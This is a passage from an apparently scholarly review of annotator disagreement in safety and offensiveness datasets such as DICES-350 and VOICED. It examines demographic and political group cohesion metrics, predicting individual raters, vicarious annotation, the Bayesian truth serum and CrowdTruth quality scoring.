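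GAI varies by region. It is 1.361 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.307 for North America and 1.222 for Western Europe, and all three remain significant after correction. Raters from the Arab world, Latin America and Oceania have a GAI of about 1.15 to 1.17, which is significant only before correction. The Indian cultural sphere (1.043) and the Sinosphere, meaning China and culturally related countries (1.002), show no significant association.

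These regional differences are reliable but small. North Americans have the highest alpha of any region, 0.143, and an XRR of 0.110 with everyone else. This means that two North Americans disagree 86% as often as they would by chance, and a North American and someone from another region disagree 89% as often. Most of the disagreement about these posts is between people from the same part of the world.

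Age matters too, unlike in DICES-350. Raters aged 30 to 50 have a GAI of 0.850, so they agree less with one another than with younger and older people. For men and women, alpha, XRR and GAI are again not significant, although some other scores, such as negentropy, are.

The most extreme values appear when region and age are combined. Raters over 50 in the Sinosphere have the highest GAI in the dataset (2.225), while those aged 30 to 50 in the same region have one of the lowest (0.405). But the 104 older raters gave fewer than one rating per post on average, so their alpha comes from the minority of posts that two or more of them rated. That alpha (0.137) isn't significant, and the GAI is high mainly because their XRR is just 0.061, the lowest in D3. It is much clearer that these raters disagree with the rest of the world than that they agree among themselves.

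The GAI of 2.172 for the 41 raters who gave their gender as "other" has the same weakness. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite this GAI as a reason to prioritize recruiting non-binary raters. It is a poor reason because the group's alpha isn't significant, though there may be good reasons to recruit them.

The 259 Western Europeans aged 18 to 30 have an alpha of 0.177, the highest in D3 that remains significant after the correction. Their XRR is also significantly high (0.126). They therefore agree unusually well both with each other and with outsiders, as Pandita and colleagues also say of political Independents.

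### Democrats, Republicans and Independents

Pandita and colleagues compared political groups on two datasets. The first, VOICED, contains the cable news comments from YouTube described earlier, with 726 raters and a median of 19 ratings per comment. The second is a toxicity dataset that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Pandita and colleagues sampled 5,000 of these comments and removed raters who reported more than one political affiliation, which left 803 raters.

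The median score for shuffled groups is in brackets.

| Group | VOICED alpha | VOICED XRR | Toxicity alpha | Toxicity XRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 (0.159) | 0.148 (0.162) | 0.283 (0.270) | 0.258 (0.271) |
| Republicans | 0.139 (0.160) | 0.154 (0.162) | 0.185 (0.271) | 0.237 (0.271) |
| Independents | 0.208 (0.160) | 0.178 (0.162) | 0.292 (0.269) | 0.266 (0.272) |
| Men | 0.178 (0.159) | 0.149 (0.163) | 0.235 (0.270) | 0.259 (0.270) |
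| Women | 0.156 (0.161) | 0.150 (0.163) | 0.283 (0.270) | 0.251 (0.270) |
| Democratic men | 0.204 (0.155) | 0.177 (0.163) | 0.157 (0.270) | 0.247 (0.272) |
| Democratic women | 0.167 (0.158) | 0.161 (0.162) | 0.303 (0.270) | 0.299 (0.271) |
| Republican men | 0.108 (0.157) | 0.150 (0.163) | 0.155 (0.275) | 0.221 (0.272) |
| Republican women | 0.170 (0.155) | 0.118 (0.162) | 0.287 (0.270) | 0.240 (0.272) |
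| Independent men | 0.203 (0.158) | 0.184 (0.162) | 0.395 (0.271) | 0.262 (0.270) |
| Independent women | 0.154 (0.160) | 0.149 (0.162) | 0.220 (0.272) | 0.282 (0.271) |

The shuffled medians are about 0.16 for VOICED and 0.27 for the toxicity sample, so raters agree more on the toxicity sample regardless of group. An alpha of 0.208 is therefore high for VOICED but would be low for the toxicity sample.

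Pandita and colleagues' main finding is that Independents agree most, both among themselves and with outsiders, while Democrats agree least with outsiders and Republicans agree least among themselves.

**Independents.** In VOICED, they have the highest alpha and XRR of the three political groups, and both scores are above the shuffled medians. Their negentropy, plurality size and voting agreement are significantly high. In the toxicity sample they still come top, but their alpha is only 0.009 above that of Democrats. Their XRR is slightly below the shuffled median, so they agree with outsiders a little less than a random group of the same size would. (The GAI gives a different ranking. Democrats are slightly ahead of Independents in VOICED, with 1.193 against 1.171, and the two groups tie at 1.097 in the toxicity sample.)

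**Democrats.** Their agreement with other raters is significantly low in VOICED. In the toxicity sample, however, Republicans agree least with outsiders.

**Republicans** have the lowest alpha in both datasets, although none of their VOICED results is significant. In the toxicity sample, their alpha, XRR and voting agreement are all significantly low. The finding about Republicans is the best-supported part of the headline claim.

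Pandita and colleagues suggest that each party contains both moderate and extreme members, who react differently to mildly offensive comments, and that Independents include fewer extreme members. One example that fits this explanation is the comment "I love me some liberal tears! Let's Go Brandon!!!", which includes a coded insult to Joe Biden. Among Independents, 85% called it offensive, compared with half of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans. But Pandita and colleagues picked their examples using the cohesion scores, and they did not measure how extreme raters' views were.

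They also write that Independent women have the highest cohesion of all, and that women are "driving" the agreement among Independents, but this depends on the choice of metric. In VOICED, Independent women have the highest negentropy and plurality size (0.925, against a shuffled median of 0.880), and both are significant. Yet their alpha and XRR are below the shuffled medians. This is probably because they gave most comments the same label, which raises plurality size but not alpha. If alpha is the better measure, Independent men are the cohesive group, since their alpha is above the shuffled median in both datasets, while the women's is below it.

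In VOICED, Republican women have the highest GAI (1.434), mostly because they agree so little with outsiders. Their XRR of 0.118 is significantly low, while their alpha is only slightly above the shuffled median. Democratic women have a voting agreement of 0.085, compared with 0.321 for all Democrats. Part of that gap comes from group size, because a smaller group has a noisier majority vote. The shuffled median is 0.274 for Democratic women and 0.414 for all Democrats. Democratic women are still far below the median for random groups of their size.

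### What changes between the two datasets

Women agree with one another slightly less than random groups do in VOICED and slightly more in the toxicity sample. Men do the opposite. Democratic men change the most between the two. In VOICED they agree well with one another and with outsiders, but in the toxicity sample both scores are below the shuffled medians and their GAI (0.635) is the lowest of any group.

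The datasets differ enough that reversals between them could be real. VOICED raters were asked about offence in comments on political news, while the toxicity data come from general social media. The groups may disagree about different things in each dataset.

Noise is at least as good an explanation. The toxicity sample has a median of three raters per comment and a minimum of one, so a subgroup often has one rater or none for a given comment. The original dataset assigned the same five raters to a batch of 20 comments, and the sample contains 250 batches. If the 108 Independent men were spread over the batches at random, about 16 batches would have two or more of them, and their alpha of 0.395, the highest in the table, would come from those batches alone.

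For five of the six combinations of party and gender, alpha is on the same side of the shuffled median in both datasets. Democratic men are the exception. Coin flips would produce at least five matches about 11% of the time, so this is mild evidence that the pattern isn't just noise.

Pandita and colleagues tentatively suggest that a project with little money might hire slightly more Independents than other raters. They warn that this could be the wrong choice where comments contain coded attacks on a small group, because most raters will miss the attacks. Independents' toxicity ratings also agree with everyone else's no better than a random group's do, which is another reason for caution.

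### How much a group says about one of its members

One conversation in DICES-350 shows why people expect demographics to matter. The user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

A majority vote among the Black raters would label the conversation unsafe, but a majority vote among the White raters would not. Even in this example, which was chosen because the groups differ so much, race is an unreliable guide to how any one person rated the conversation. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 of these raters would be correct for 25 of them, and guessing according to each rater's race would be correct for 32.

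To estimate such effects across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, Homan and colleagues used multilevel models. In simplified form, the rating that rater $i$ gives conversation $j$ is

$$Q_{ij} = \alpha + a_i + c_j + \beta_1 X_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k X_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\alpha$ is a baseline, $a_i$ is how strict this rater is in general, $c_j$ is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters in general, each $X$ records whether the rater belongs to a certain group, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains. The fuller models also let the effect of race depend on gender, age or education.

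Race and gender had no clear effect separately, but they did in combination. For instance, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. Age had a strong effect, but Homan and colleagues are inconsistent about its direction. In their results, each older generation is associated with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, while in their discussion, younger raters are more likely to choose "unsafe". An effect of age doesn't conflict with the lack of one in GRASP, because a generation can be stricter on average without its members agreeing about which conversations are unsafe.

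Some striking estimates depend on very few people. Homan and colleagues describe Indigenous raters with at most a high school education as a "staggering" 3.12 times more likely than White raters to call content unsafe. The study had ten Indigenous raters in total, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference.

A model with terms only for individual raters and conversations explains 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raises this to 60.4%, though the two models may cover different raters, since 44 people gave no race. The small increase suggests that demographics add little once one knows the individual. It does not show that demographics explain less than 2% of the variation. If every Black rater were stricter by the same amount, the simpler model would already have recorded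 this as the strictness of each individual, and adding race would barely help.

The 28.1% that the added terms explain without the individual ones does not isolate the contribution of demographics either. Using it would be the opposite mistake, since it also includes the phase of data collection. Phase made the largest difference to the ratings, probably because the last phase had more unsafe conversations.

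Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) also found in *P1SCO* that content matters more than demographics. They asked 543 people in the UK and the US which of ten social meanings, such as support, conflict or romance, they saw in social media comments. The platform a comment came from had the strongest effect on the labels, while gender, age and education had modest effects. Men and women chose labels in significantly different proportions, but with roughly 50,000 labels even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The association between gender and choice of label was only about 0.05 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1.

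Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that raters from the same demographic group agree more with one another than raters in the whole pool do. Their alpha values support this only in some cases. For "conflict" on Reddit, alpha is 0.32 overall, 0.36 among men and 0.27 among women, while on Instagram women agree slightly more than men.

### Predicting individual raters

A more direct test is to train a model to predict each rater's labels and see whether demographics improve the predictions. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 5,002 raters from the Kumar toxicity data in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

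The researchers' basic model has a shared component that reads the comment and a separate output layer for each rater. They then added a layer for each demographic group and, as a control, tested groups to which raters were assigned at random. For male raters, the macro F1 score (which has a maximum of 100 and weights the toxic and non-toxic labels equally) was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. Real groups made no significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

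In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) point out two weaknesses in this experiment. It tests one attribute at a time, so it would miss effects that depend on a combination such as race and gender. Most raters also labelled only around 20 comments, which is very little data for training a separate layer for each rater.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including DICES-350. Along with each text, the model received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, both, or neither.

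When the test raters also appeared in the training data, their demographic profiles improved predictions somewhat, and their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding the profile to the ID number didn't improve predictions further. When the test raters were new to the model, the profile barely helped.

If the model had learned how groups such as older Black women tend to rate, that knowledge should have helped with new raters. To find out what it had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of attributes with raters who shared theirs with others. The improvement was largest for raters with unique profiles, with no consistent improvement for the others. The model was apparently using the profiles to identify individual raters whose labels it had already seen.

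This is the best evidence that demographics add little to the prediction of individuals' ratings, but all the raters were in the US, and the profiles left out political leaning, which may matter more than age or education for political comments. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from a 2023 paper by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

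Zhang and Çöltekin reach the opposite conclusion from the Kumar data, using profiles of eight attributes that include political ideology. Their F1 score for toxic comments rises from 0.486 with the text alone to 0.645 with the profiles.

Much of that gain seems to come from a weak baseline. The text-only model learned from majority labels but had to predict individual ones. It also did much better with other text encoders, the components that turn a comment into numbers. With RoBERTa, it scores 0.613 and the best score with profiles is still 0.645, so the gain falls from 0.159 to 0.032.

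The name-tag problem applies to the rest of the gain. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the test comments out of the training data but not the test raters. Their figures imply that about two thirds of the raters in the toxicity test set also appear in the training set, and a profile of eight attributes will often fit only one person. They report no test that holds out all the labels of some raters, which would check for this problem. Such a test would be worth running because their profiles include the political information that the 2025 experiment lacked.

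## Asking raters to answer for another group

A rater's group only weakly predicts how that rater will label a text, so researchers who want to know what Republicans think of a comment usually have to pay some Republicans to read it. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked people outside a group to predict its members' judgments. This method is called vicarious annotation, and a vicarious rating is one rater's answer to how a member of another group would judge an item.

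Two papers on the same ratings reach opposite conclusions about how well raters can answer for another group. The 2023 paper concluded that neither people nor language models can predict how raters of a given political leaning will respond. A year later Pandita and colleagues, including all six people who wrote the earlier paper, concluded that Independents can effectively approximate the views of Democrats and Republicans.

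### Nine viewpoints on one comment

The vicarious question was how offensive people with different political beliefs would find the comment. Each rater answered it twice, once for each party they didn't belong to (counting Independents as a party). Three parties therefore give nine viewpoints on a comment, three personal and six vicarious. For the comment quoted earlier, which mocks Democrats over abortions and Covid deaths, they are:

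| Who answers | About Democrats | About Republicans | About Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Own view (66% offended) | Prediction | Prediction |
| Republicans | Prediction | Own view (78% offended) | Prediction |
| Independents | Prediction | Prediction | Own view (100% offended) |

The six predictions help explain why raters disagree. Suppose a rater says that a sarcastic comment is not offensive. If they missed the sarcasm, they will probably say that nobody else would be offended either. If they noticed it and didn't mind, they may well answer "no" for themselves and "yes" for the comment's targets. A single round of personal ratings can't separate these two cases.

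But the question doesn't specify whether the rater should imagine a typical Republican or any Republican who might object. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, describe the question as whether people with other leanings "may find the text offensive". A rater who took "may" literally would say yes to nearly every text.

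Raters chose among several answers, but according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for VOICED Dataset*, the yes-or-no labels count everything except "not at all offensive" as offensive. The label is therefore the same whether a rater expects Republicans to be faintly annoyed or furious.

A single answer also can't show that a group is divided. Suppose 40% of Republicans would be offended by a comment and every Independent knows this. If asked how a typical Republican would label it, the Independents should all answer "not offensive". Anyone who treated their answers as a poll of Republicans would conclude that none would be offended, even though every rater knew the true figure. Asking for a percentage avoids this, but Weerasooriya and colleagues didn't ask for one.

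### What a recruiter hopes to save

Pandita and Homan argue that vicarious ratings can show whether one group can be trusted to reflect the opinions of another. If the first group can be, a project could recruit fewer people from the second.

A project that needs six raters from each of the three parties must have 18 people read every comment. If Independents could predict the other parties perfectly, six Independents could each read the comment and answer once for each party. The project would still pay for 18 answers, but it would save money because there would be fewer readings and no need to find Democrats and Republicans. Avoiding that search isn't worth much on a large American crowdwork site, where both are plentiful, but it would be worth far more for small groups, such as the Indigenous raters in the chatbot-safety study by Homan and colleagues, who were ten of the 252 raters.

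The project still needs some ratings from the target group to check the outsiders' predictions. It could have members of the group rate a sample of the comments, measure how well outsiders predict those ratings, and use outsiders' predictions for the rest. This works only if the sample resembles the remaining comments, including in topic.

Hiring more outsiders doesn't correct a mistake that they share. If $b$ is the gap between how often outsiders answer "offensive" and how often the group itself does, $v$ is the variance of a single answer and $K$ is the number of outsiders, then the expected squared error of their estimate is

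$$b^2 + \frac{v}{K}$$

Suppose that 40% of Republicans find a comment offensive, but 60% of the answers outsiders give on their behalf are "offensive". Then $b$ is 0.2 and $v$ is 0.24. The typical error is 28 percentage points with six outsiders and 20 points with 600. Six randomly chosen Republicans would be about as accurate as the 600 outsiders, because $b$ is zero for Republicans and their typical error is therefore $\sqrt{0.24/6} = 0.2$, or 20 points.

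### The Bayesian truth serum

Weerasooriya and colleagues mention an older method that also asks people about other people's answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, wanted to reward honest answers that nobody can check, such as whether a person finds a joke offensive. Paying people for matching the majority would encourage those with unusual opinions to hide them.

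Under the Bayesian truth serum, each respondent gives their own answer and predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. For a respondent who chose answer $k$, the score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the share who actually gave answer $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), and $y_j$ is this respondent's own prediction. The first part rewards surprisingly common answers. The second rewards accurate predictions, and has a maximum of zero. (The general version lets the organiser give the second part more or less weight.)

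Suppose everyone predicts that 25% of raters will call a comment offensive, and 40% do. Calling it offensive scores $\ln(0.40/0.25)$, or 0.47, while calling it inoffensive scores $\ln(0.60/0.75)$, or −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because more raters gave it than predicted. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

This should make people honest because each person's own reaction is evidence of how common that reaction is. Someone who is offended should expect offence to be a bit more common than people who weren't offended do. They should therefore think that the average prediction is too low and that "offensive" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. The same reasoning applies to someone who isn't offended, so both expect to do best by telling the truth. Prelec shows that this holds even for respondents who believe they are in the minority.

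The argument holds only if there are many respondents who share the same background beliefs and differ only in their own opinions. That is a strong assumption for Democrats and Republicans. If the two parties have different ideas of what the public is like, a gap between predictions and answers may reflect those ideas.

The truth serum uses predictions to get honest answers from respondents about themselves, while vicarious annotation treats predictions as data about another group. Prelec's respondents predict, as percentages, how the population they belong to will answer, and their score depends partly on how accurate those predictions are. Raters for VOICED gave a single answer about a group they did not belong to. The proof that respondents score best by answering honestly therefore doesn't apply to vicarious annotation. It wouldn't be enough if it did, because a rater can honestly report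 how they think Republicans would answer and still be wrong.

Prelec later helped develop a method that comes closer to correcting wrong answers. It picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg often expect to be outvoted, so "no" is more common than predicted and the method selects it. MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

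Those questions have correct answers, but the question of whether a comment is offensive usually doesn't have one in the same sense. The method might still help with coded insults, because whether a phrase has a hidden meaning is a matter of fact, and the few raters who know the meaning probably also know that most people don't.

### How VOICED was built

VOICED began as a noise audit of classifiers. In a noise audit, several judges get the same cases and the auditor measures how far their verdicts vary. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine classifiers, trained on well-known datasets of offensive speech, on comments sampled from 92 million on the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

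The classifiers' judgments of these comments varied greatly, so a platform's choice of classifier would decide whether many of the comments stayed up. The variation presumably arose in part because the classifiers were trained on labels from different raters who followed different instructions, and therefore on different notions of what counts as "offensive".

Weerasooriya and colleagues then used disagreement among the nine classifiers to choose which comments people would rate. This is a sensible way to spend a rating budget, since having 20 raters agree that a comment about the weather is harmless adds little information. But the resulting agreement scores don't describe ordinary YouTube comments, on which people would probably agree more.

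The topics aren't typical either. According to Hugging Face, half of the comments are general, a quarter are about abortion and a quarter are about guns. For each batch of 30 comments, a rater from Mechanical Turk gave 90 answers about offence, 60 of them on behalf of other people. Raters also said whether each comment was acceptable online and on social networks, and whether the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections had been fair.

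About 20 people rated each comment, with at least six from each party. That minimum is one of the dataset's main strengths, because every comment has both predictions from outsiders and ratings from the target group to check them against. But six is still a fairly small number of raters. If three of six Republicans call a comment offensive, a seventh would decide the majority.

The 2023 and 2024 papers count the comments and raters slightly differently, so very small differences between their results may not mean anything.

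### How accurate the predictions were

Weerasooriya and colleagues measured agreement between parties with Cohen's kappa, using one label per party for each comment. On personal ratings, the highest kappa between any two parties was 0.43. If labels were evenly split between "offensive" and "not offensive", that kappa would mean the two parties agreed on about 72% of comments, compared with 50% by chance.

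Republicans were the worst at predicting what other parties would find offensive, and were also the hardest to predict. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other most when answering for Republicans, but they often mispredicted Republicans' own answers.

Disagreement among Republicans can explain at least some of the errors that Democrats and Independents make in predicting Republican ratings. Republicans have the lowest alpha of the three parties on personal ratings (0.139), so there is less of a common Republican view to predict. When raters agree so little, the majority vote of six or seven of them will often differ from that of another six or seven, so some predictions counted as wrong would have been right with a different set of Republicans. Democrats and Independents may also share a caricature of Republicans.

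In either case, agreement between two outside groups is a bad substitute for checking with the target group. A project that recruited only Democrats and Independents would have been most confident about Republicans, the group whose ratings those raters predicted worst.

Disagreement between the parties was considerably larger on abortion and guns. This matters for the recruitment argument because those are topics where a moderation team most needs to know what each side thinks. A project whose predictors do well on general political comments can't assume they will do as well on abortion, and should test them on that topic separately.

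### How far predictors agree with one another

Pandita and colleagues reanalyzed these ratings using the GRASP metrics and made three comparisons. Two of them concern agreement among the people making the predictions, and one table of alphas covers both. Its rows show who answered, and its columns show whom the answers were about.

| Who answers | About Democrats | About Republicans | About Independents |
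|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 (own view) | 0.172 | 0.143 |
| Republicans | 0.164 | 0.139 (own view) | 0.141 |
| Independents | 0.220 | 0.188 | 0.208 (own view) |

Each row compares a group's predictions with its own personal ratings. Republicans agree with one another more when they answer for Democrats than when they answer for themselves, and very slightly more when they answer for Independents. Their negentropy and plurality size rise too.

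Pandita and colleagues write that the same is true of Democrats answering for Independents, but their numbers don't really support this. Alpha falls from 0.176 to 0.143, plurality size stays at 0.815, and negentropy rises only from 0.323 to 0.328. When Democrats answer for Republicans, all three scores are lower than when they give their own views. Independents agree more when they answer for Democrats and less when they answer for Republicans, on all three metrics.

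Each column compares other groups' predictions with the target group's own ratings. Independents agree more about what offends Republicans (0.188) than Republicans do (0.139), and more about what offends Democrats (0.220) than Democrats do (0.176). Negentropy and plurality size show the same pattern. Democrats and Republicans each agree less among themselves about what offends Independents than Independents do. The results are mixed when Democrats and Republicans predict each other. For example, Democrats have a higher alpha about Republicans than Republicans have about themselves, but a lower negentropy and plurality size.

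When outsiders predicting a group's ratings agree with each other more than the group's members do, they may be stereotyping, since people who share a simple picture of Republicans will give similar answers. But well-informed outsiders would also agree more, because the vicarious question arguably has one correct answer, while each rater has their own correct answer to the personal question. If 60% of Republicans find a comment offensive, their own ratings divide 60 to 40, but outsiders who know this and have a typical Republican in mind should all say "offensive".

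In-group cohesion therefore can't tell knowledge from prejudice. That takes the remaining comparison, between the predictions and what the target group said.

### Agreement with the target group

The table gives three cross-group scores from Pandita and colleagues. The last column, calculated from their figures, is Wong and colleagues' normalised XRR, which adjusts for disagreement within each group.

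| Who predicts | For whom | XRR | Cross-negentropy | Voting agreement | Normalised XRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.140 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.82 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.183 | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.93 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.127 | 0.259 | 0.247 | 0.82 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.163 | 0.343 | 0.354 | 1.01 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.145 | 0.416 | 0.268 | 0.84 |
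| Republicans | Independents | 0.171 | 0.421 | 0.323 | 1.00 |

Independents predict Republicans better than Democrats do, and predict Democrats better than Republicans do. Republicans predict Independents better than Democrats do. All three cross-group metrics give the same order for each predicted group, but they come from the same ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

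Democrats do worst in both of their comparisons, and Pandita and colleagues describe them as the most isolated group. This contradicts the 2023 finding that Republicans are the worst predictors. The different metrics don't obviously explain the contradiction. Voting agreement, like the kappa in the 2023 paper, compares blocs, and Democrats still score lower on it (0.247 and 0.268) than Republicans (0.330 and 0.323). Some difference in how the two papers' data were prepared or scored must be responsible. Until someone identifies that difference, it would be unwise to rely on either claim about which party predicts worst.

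Outsiders predict Republicans' ratings slightly less accurately than those of the other two parties. The XRR between outsiders' predictions and the group's own ratings averages 0.145 for Republicans and about 0.16 for the other two.

The differences look larger in the table than they would in practice. If every group gave the more common label to 75% of comments, a randomly chosen Republican and a randomly chosen outsider would disagree on 37.5% of comments by chance. At an XRR of 0.163, Independents' predictions would differ from Republicans' labels on 31.4% of comments. At an XRR of 0.127, Democrats' predictions would differ on 32.7%. Asking an Independent instead of a Democrat would therefore avoid about one disagreement per hundred comments.

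It is greater for majority votes. With the same assumption, a voting agreement of 0.354 means that the Independents' vote is wrong about Republicans on 24 comments in a hundred, and 0.247 means that the Democrats' vote is wrong on 28. Always guessing the more common label would be wrong on 25. (It would also be useless for finding the comments that Republicans see differently, which is why the chance-corrected scores give it no credit.)

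### Can Independents stand in for both parties?

The ranking of the groups isn't much evidence by itself. It rests on three comparisons, one each for Democrats, Republicans and Independents, of how well the other two groups predict them. Each group therefore competes in two. If coin flips decided all three, some group would win both of its comparisons three times out of four, so the evidence that Independents are the better predictors has to come from the size of their lead.

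Few of the 42 scores in Pandita and colleagues' table of vicarious results are statistically significant. At the nominal 5% level, chance alone would make about two of them significant, or about four given the test's separate 5% threshold in each tail. The test compares each score with the scores of shuffled groups, and doesn't compare Independents with Democrats. Pandita and colleagues call the voting agreement of 0.354 for Independents predicting Republicans "significantly higher" than the 0.247 for Democrats. Both are above what shuffled groups typically scored, but they report no test of the difference between the two.

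The low XRR values are a weaker objection than they seem, because Republicans also agree little with one another. Two Republicans picked at random have an alpha of 0.139, which is lower than the XRR of 0.163, and nobody could closely match individual Republicans who differ this much. The normalised XRR adjusts for this disagreement. For Independents predicting Republicans it is 1.01, which suggests that the predictions would track Republicans' ratings closely if both were averaged over a very large number of people. For Democrats it is 0.82, which suggests that their picture of Republicans is systematically wrong in some way.

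The voting agreement fits this reading. If two groups of six raters had alphas of 0.188 and 0.139 and the same underlying view of every comment, their voting agreement would be about 0.36, according to a rough calculation that assumes evenly split votes. The Independents' actual score is 0.354. The noise from using only six raters per group may therefore explain most of the Independents' errors about Republicans.

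This is the best argument that Independents can stand in for both parties, and it is stronger than the one in the paper. It is still fragile, because each ratio is calculated from three noisy scores. For example, the alpha of 0.139 for Republicans isn't significantly different from the 0.160 for shuffled groups. If the true alpha for Republicans were 0.160, the normalised XRR for Independents predicting Republicans would be 0.94.

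A more serious problem is that the vicarious question may not bring outsiders' answers any closer to the target group's. Pandita and colleagues compare the predictions with one another and with personal ratings within each group, but they don't test whether outsiders match the target group better by predicting its answers than by giving their own. Their figures allow a rough check. The second column below gives the XRR between a group's personal ratings and those of the other two parties combined, which is roughly an average of its agreement with each.

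| Who answers | Own ratings, against both other parties | Predicting Democrats | Predicting Republicans | Predicting Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.148 | – | 0.127 | 0.145 |
| Republicans | 0.154 | 0.140 | – | 0.171 |
| Independents | 0.178 | 0.183 | 0.163 | – |

Both of the Democrats' predictions score below their own ratings, so Democrats apparently matched other groups slightly less well when they predicted those groups' reactions than when they gave their own opinions. For Republicans and Independents, one prediction scores higher than their own ratings and the other scores lower. None of these gaps is large, and a proper test would compare each pair of parties separately, but these results show no sign that asking raters to predict another group improves on asking for their own opinion.

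If that holds up, a project could drop the two vicarious questions and save the money. Independents' high scores would then mostly reflect how close their own opinions are to everyone else's, at least on VOICED, and would be weak evidence of insight into partisans. Pandita and colleagues give a reason to expect this closeness: Independents split their votes between the two parties in most elections.

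Vicarious questions should be most likely to help on topics where the parties differ most, because a rater's own opinion is a poor guide to the other side's on those topics. Abortion and guns make up half of VOICED, so somebody could test this with the existing data by comparing predictions with personal ratings on those topics alone.

Pandita and colleagues also suggest how to divide a recruitment budget. They would guarantee Democrats a minimum share because other raters don't represent their beliefs, but not a very large share because Democrats predict others badly. They would give more of it to Democratic women than to Democratic men because the women's answers vary more. The argument for a Democratic minimum fits the personal ratings, where Democrats have the lowest XRR, but fits the vicarious ratings poorly. Independents' predictions of Democrats have the highest XRR of the six sets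 of predictions, so if Independents can stand in for either party, the evidence is best for Democrats.

**Asking raters to answer for another group fails most clearly with coded insults.** Pandita and colleagues warn that most raters miss coded attacks on small groups, and this applies even more to vicarious ratings. For example, far-right users have put triple brackets around surnames to mark people as Jewish. A rater who doesn't know this sees odd punctuation and answers "not offensive" for themselves and for every group they are asked about. Other uninformed raters do the same, so they agree perfectly on the wrong label.

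Average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. If 1% of comments contain such a code, outsiders can miss every one and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. The project also decided it didn't need to recruit the people who could point out the error.

Pandita and Homan still think the cohesion results could make recruitment more efficient, but they caution that the findings may not extend to education, cultural background or economic status. They add that three political labels are crude, since a person can be Republican on social questions and liberal on economic ones. The idea is also difficult to apply to other kinds of groups. Independents seem to do well in VOICED partly because they sit between the two parties, and race and religion have no equivalent middle group whose members could answer for everyone else.

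## Scoring raters by agreement and removing the low scorers

Some of the disagreement in VOICED and the toxicity sample presumably comes from raters who weren't paying attention. Pandita and colleagues scored every rater with CrowdTruth, a set of quality measures based on agreement, then removed the lowest scorers and recalculated their results. Agreement rose almost everywhere. In the toxicity sample, removing twelve people moved Republicans from the least cohesive party to the most cohesive. This doesn't show that the labels got better, because the scores also measure agreement.

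### How CrowdTruth scores a rater

A simple agreement score can be too low for a good rater who was given ambiguous comments, and a bad rater can make a clear comment look ambiguous. In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) try to avoid both mistakes by scoring raters, items and labels together and using each kind of score to weight the others.

The algorithm turns each answer into a vector with one number for each possible label, so "offensive" is (1, 0) and "not offensive" is (0, 1). It compares vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match. Two raters who each pick one label have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The algorithm also adds up the other raters' vectors and compares each rater's vector with the total. If four of the other raters say "offensive" and one says "not offensive", the total is (4, 1). An answer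 of "offensive" has a similarity of 0.97 to that total, and "not offensive" has 0.24.

Every quality score starts at 1. The worker quality score (WQS) of rater $i$ is then the product of two averages:

$$\text{WQS}(i) = \text{WWA}(i)\times\text{WUA}(i)$$

$$\text{WWA}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j,u} s_{iju}\,\text{WQS}(j)\,\text{UQS}(u)}{\sum_{j,u}\text{WQS}(j)\,\text{UQS}(u)}, \qquad \text{WUA}(i) = \frac{\sum_u s_{iu}\,\text{UQS}(u)}{\sum_u \text{UQS}(u)}$$

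Here $s_{iju}$ is the similarity between raters $i$ and $j$ on item $u$, and $s_{iu}$ is the similarity between rater $i$ and all the other raters combined. UQS, the item's quality score, is the average similarity between pairs of its raters, weighted by the raters' scores. Each label also gets a score for how likely a second rater is to use it when a first one has, and these scores weight the vectors' components. The algorithm recalculates all the scores, using the latest ones as weights, until they stop changing.

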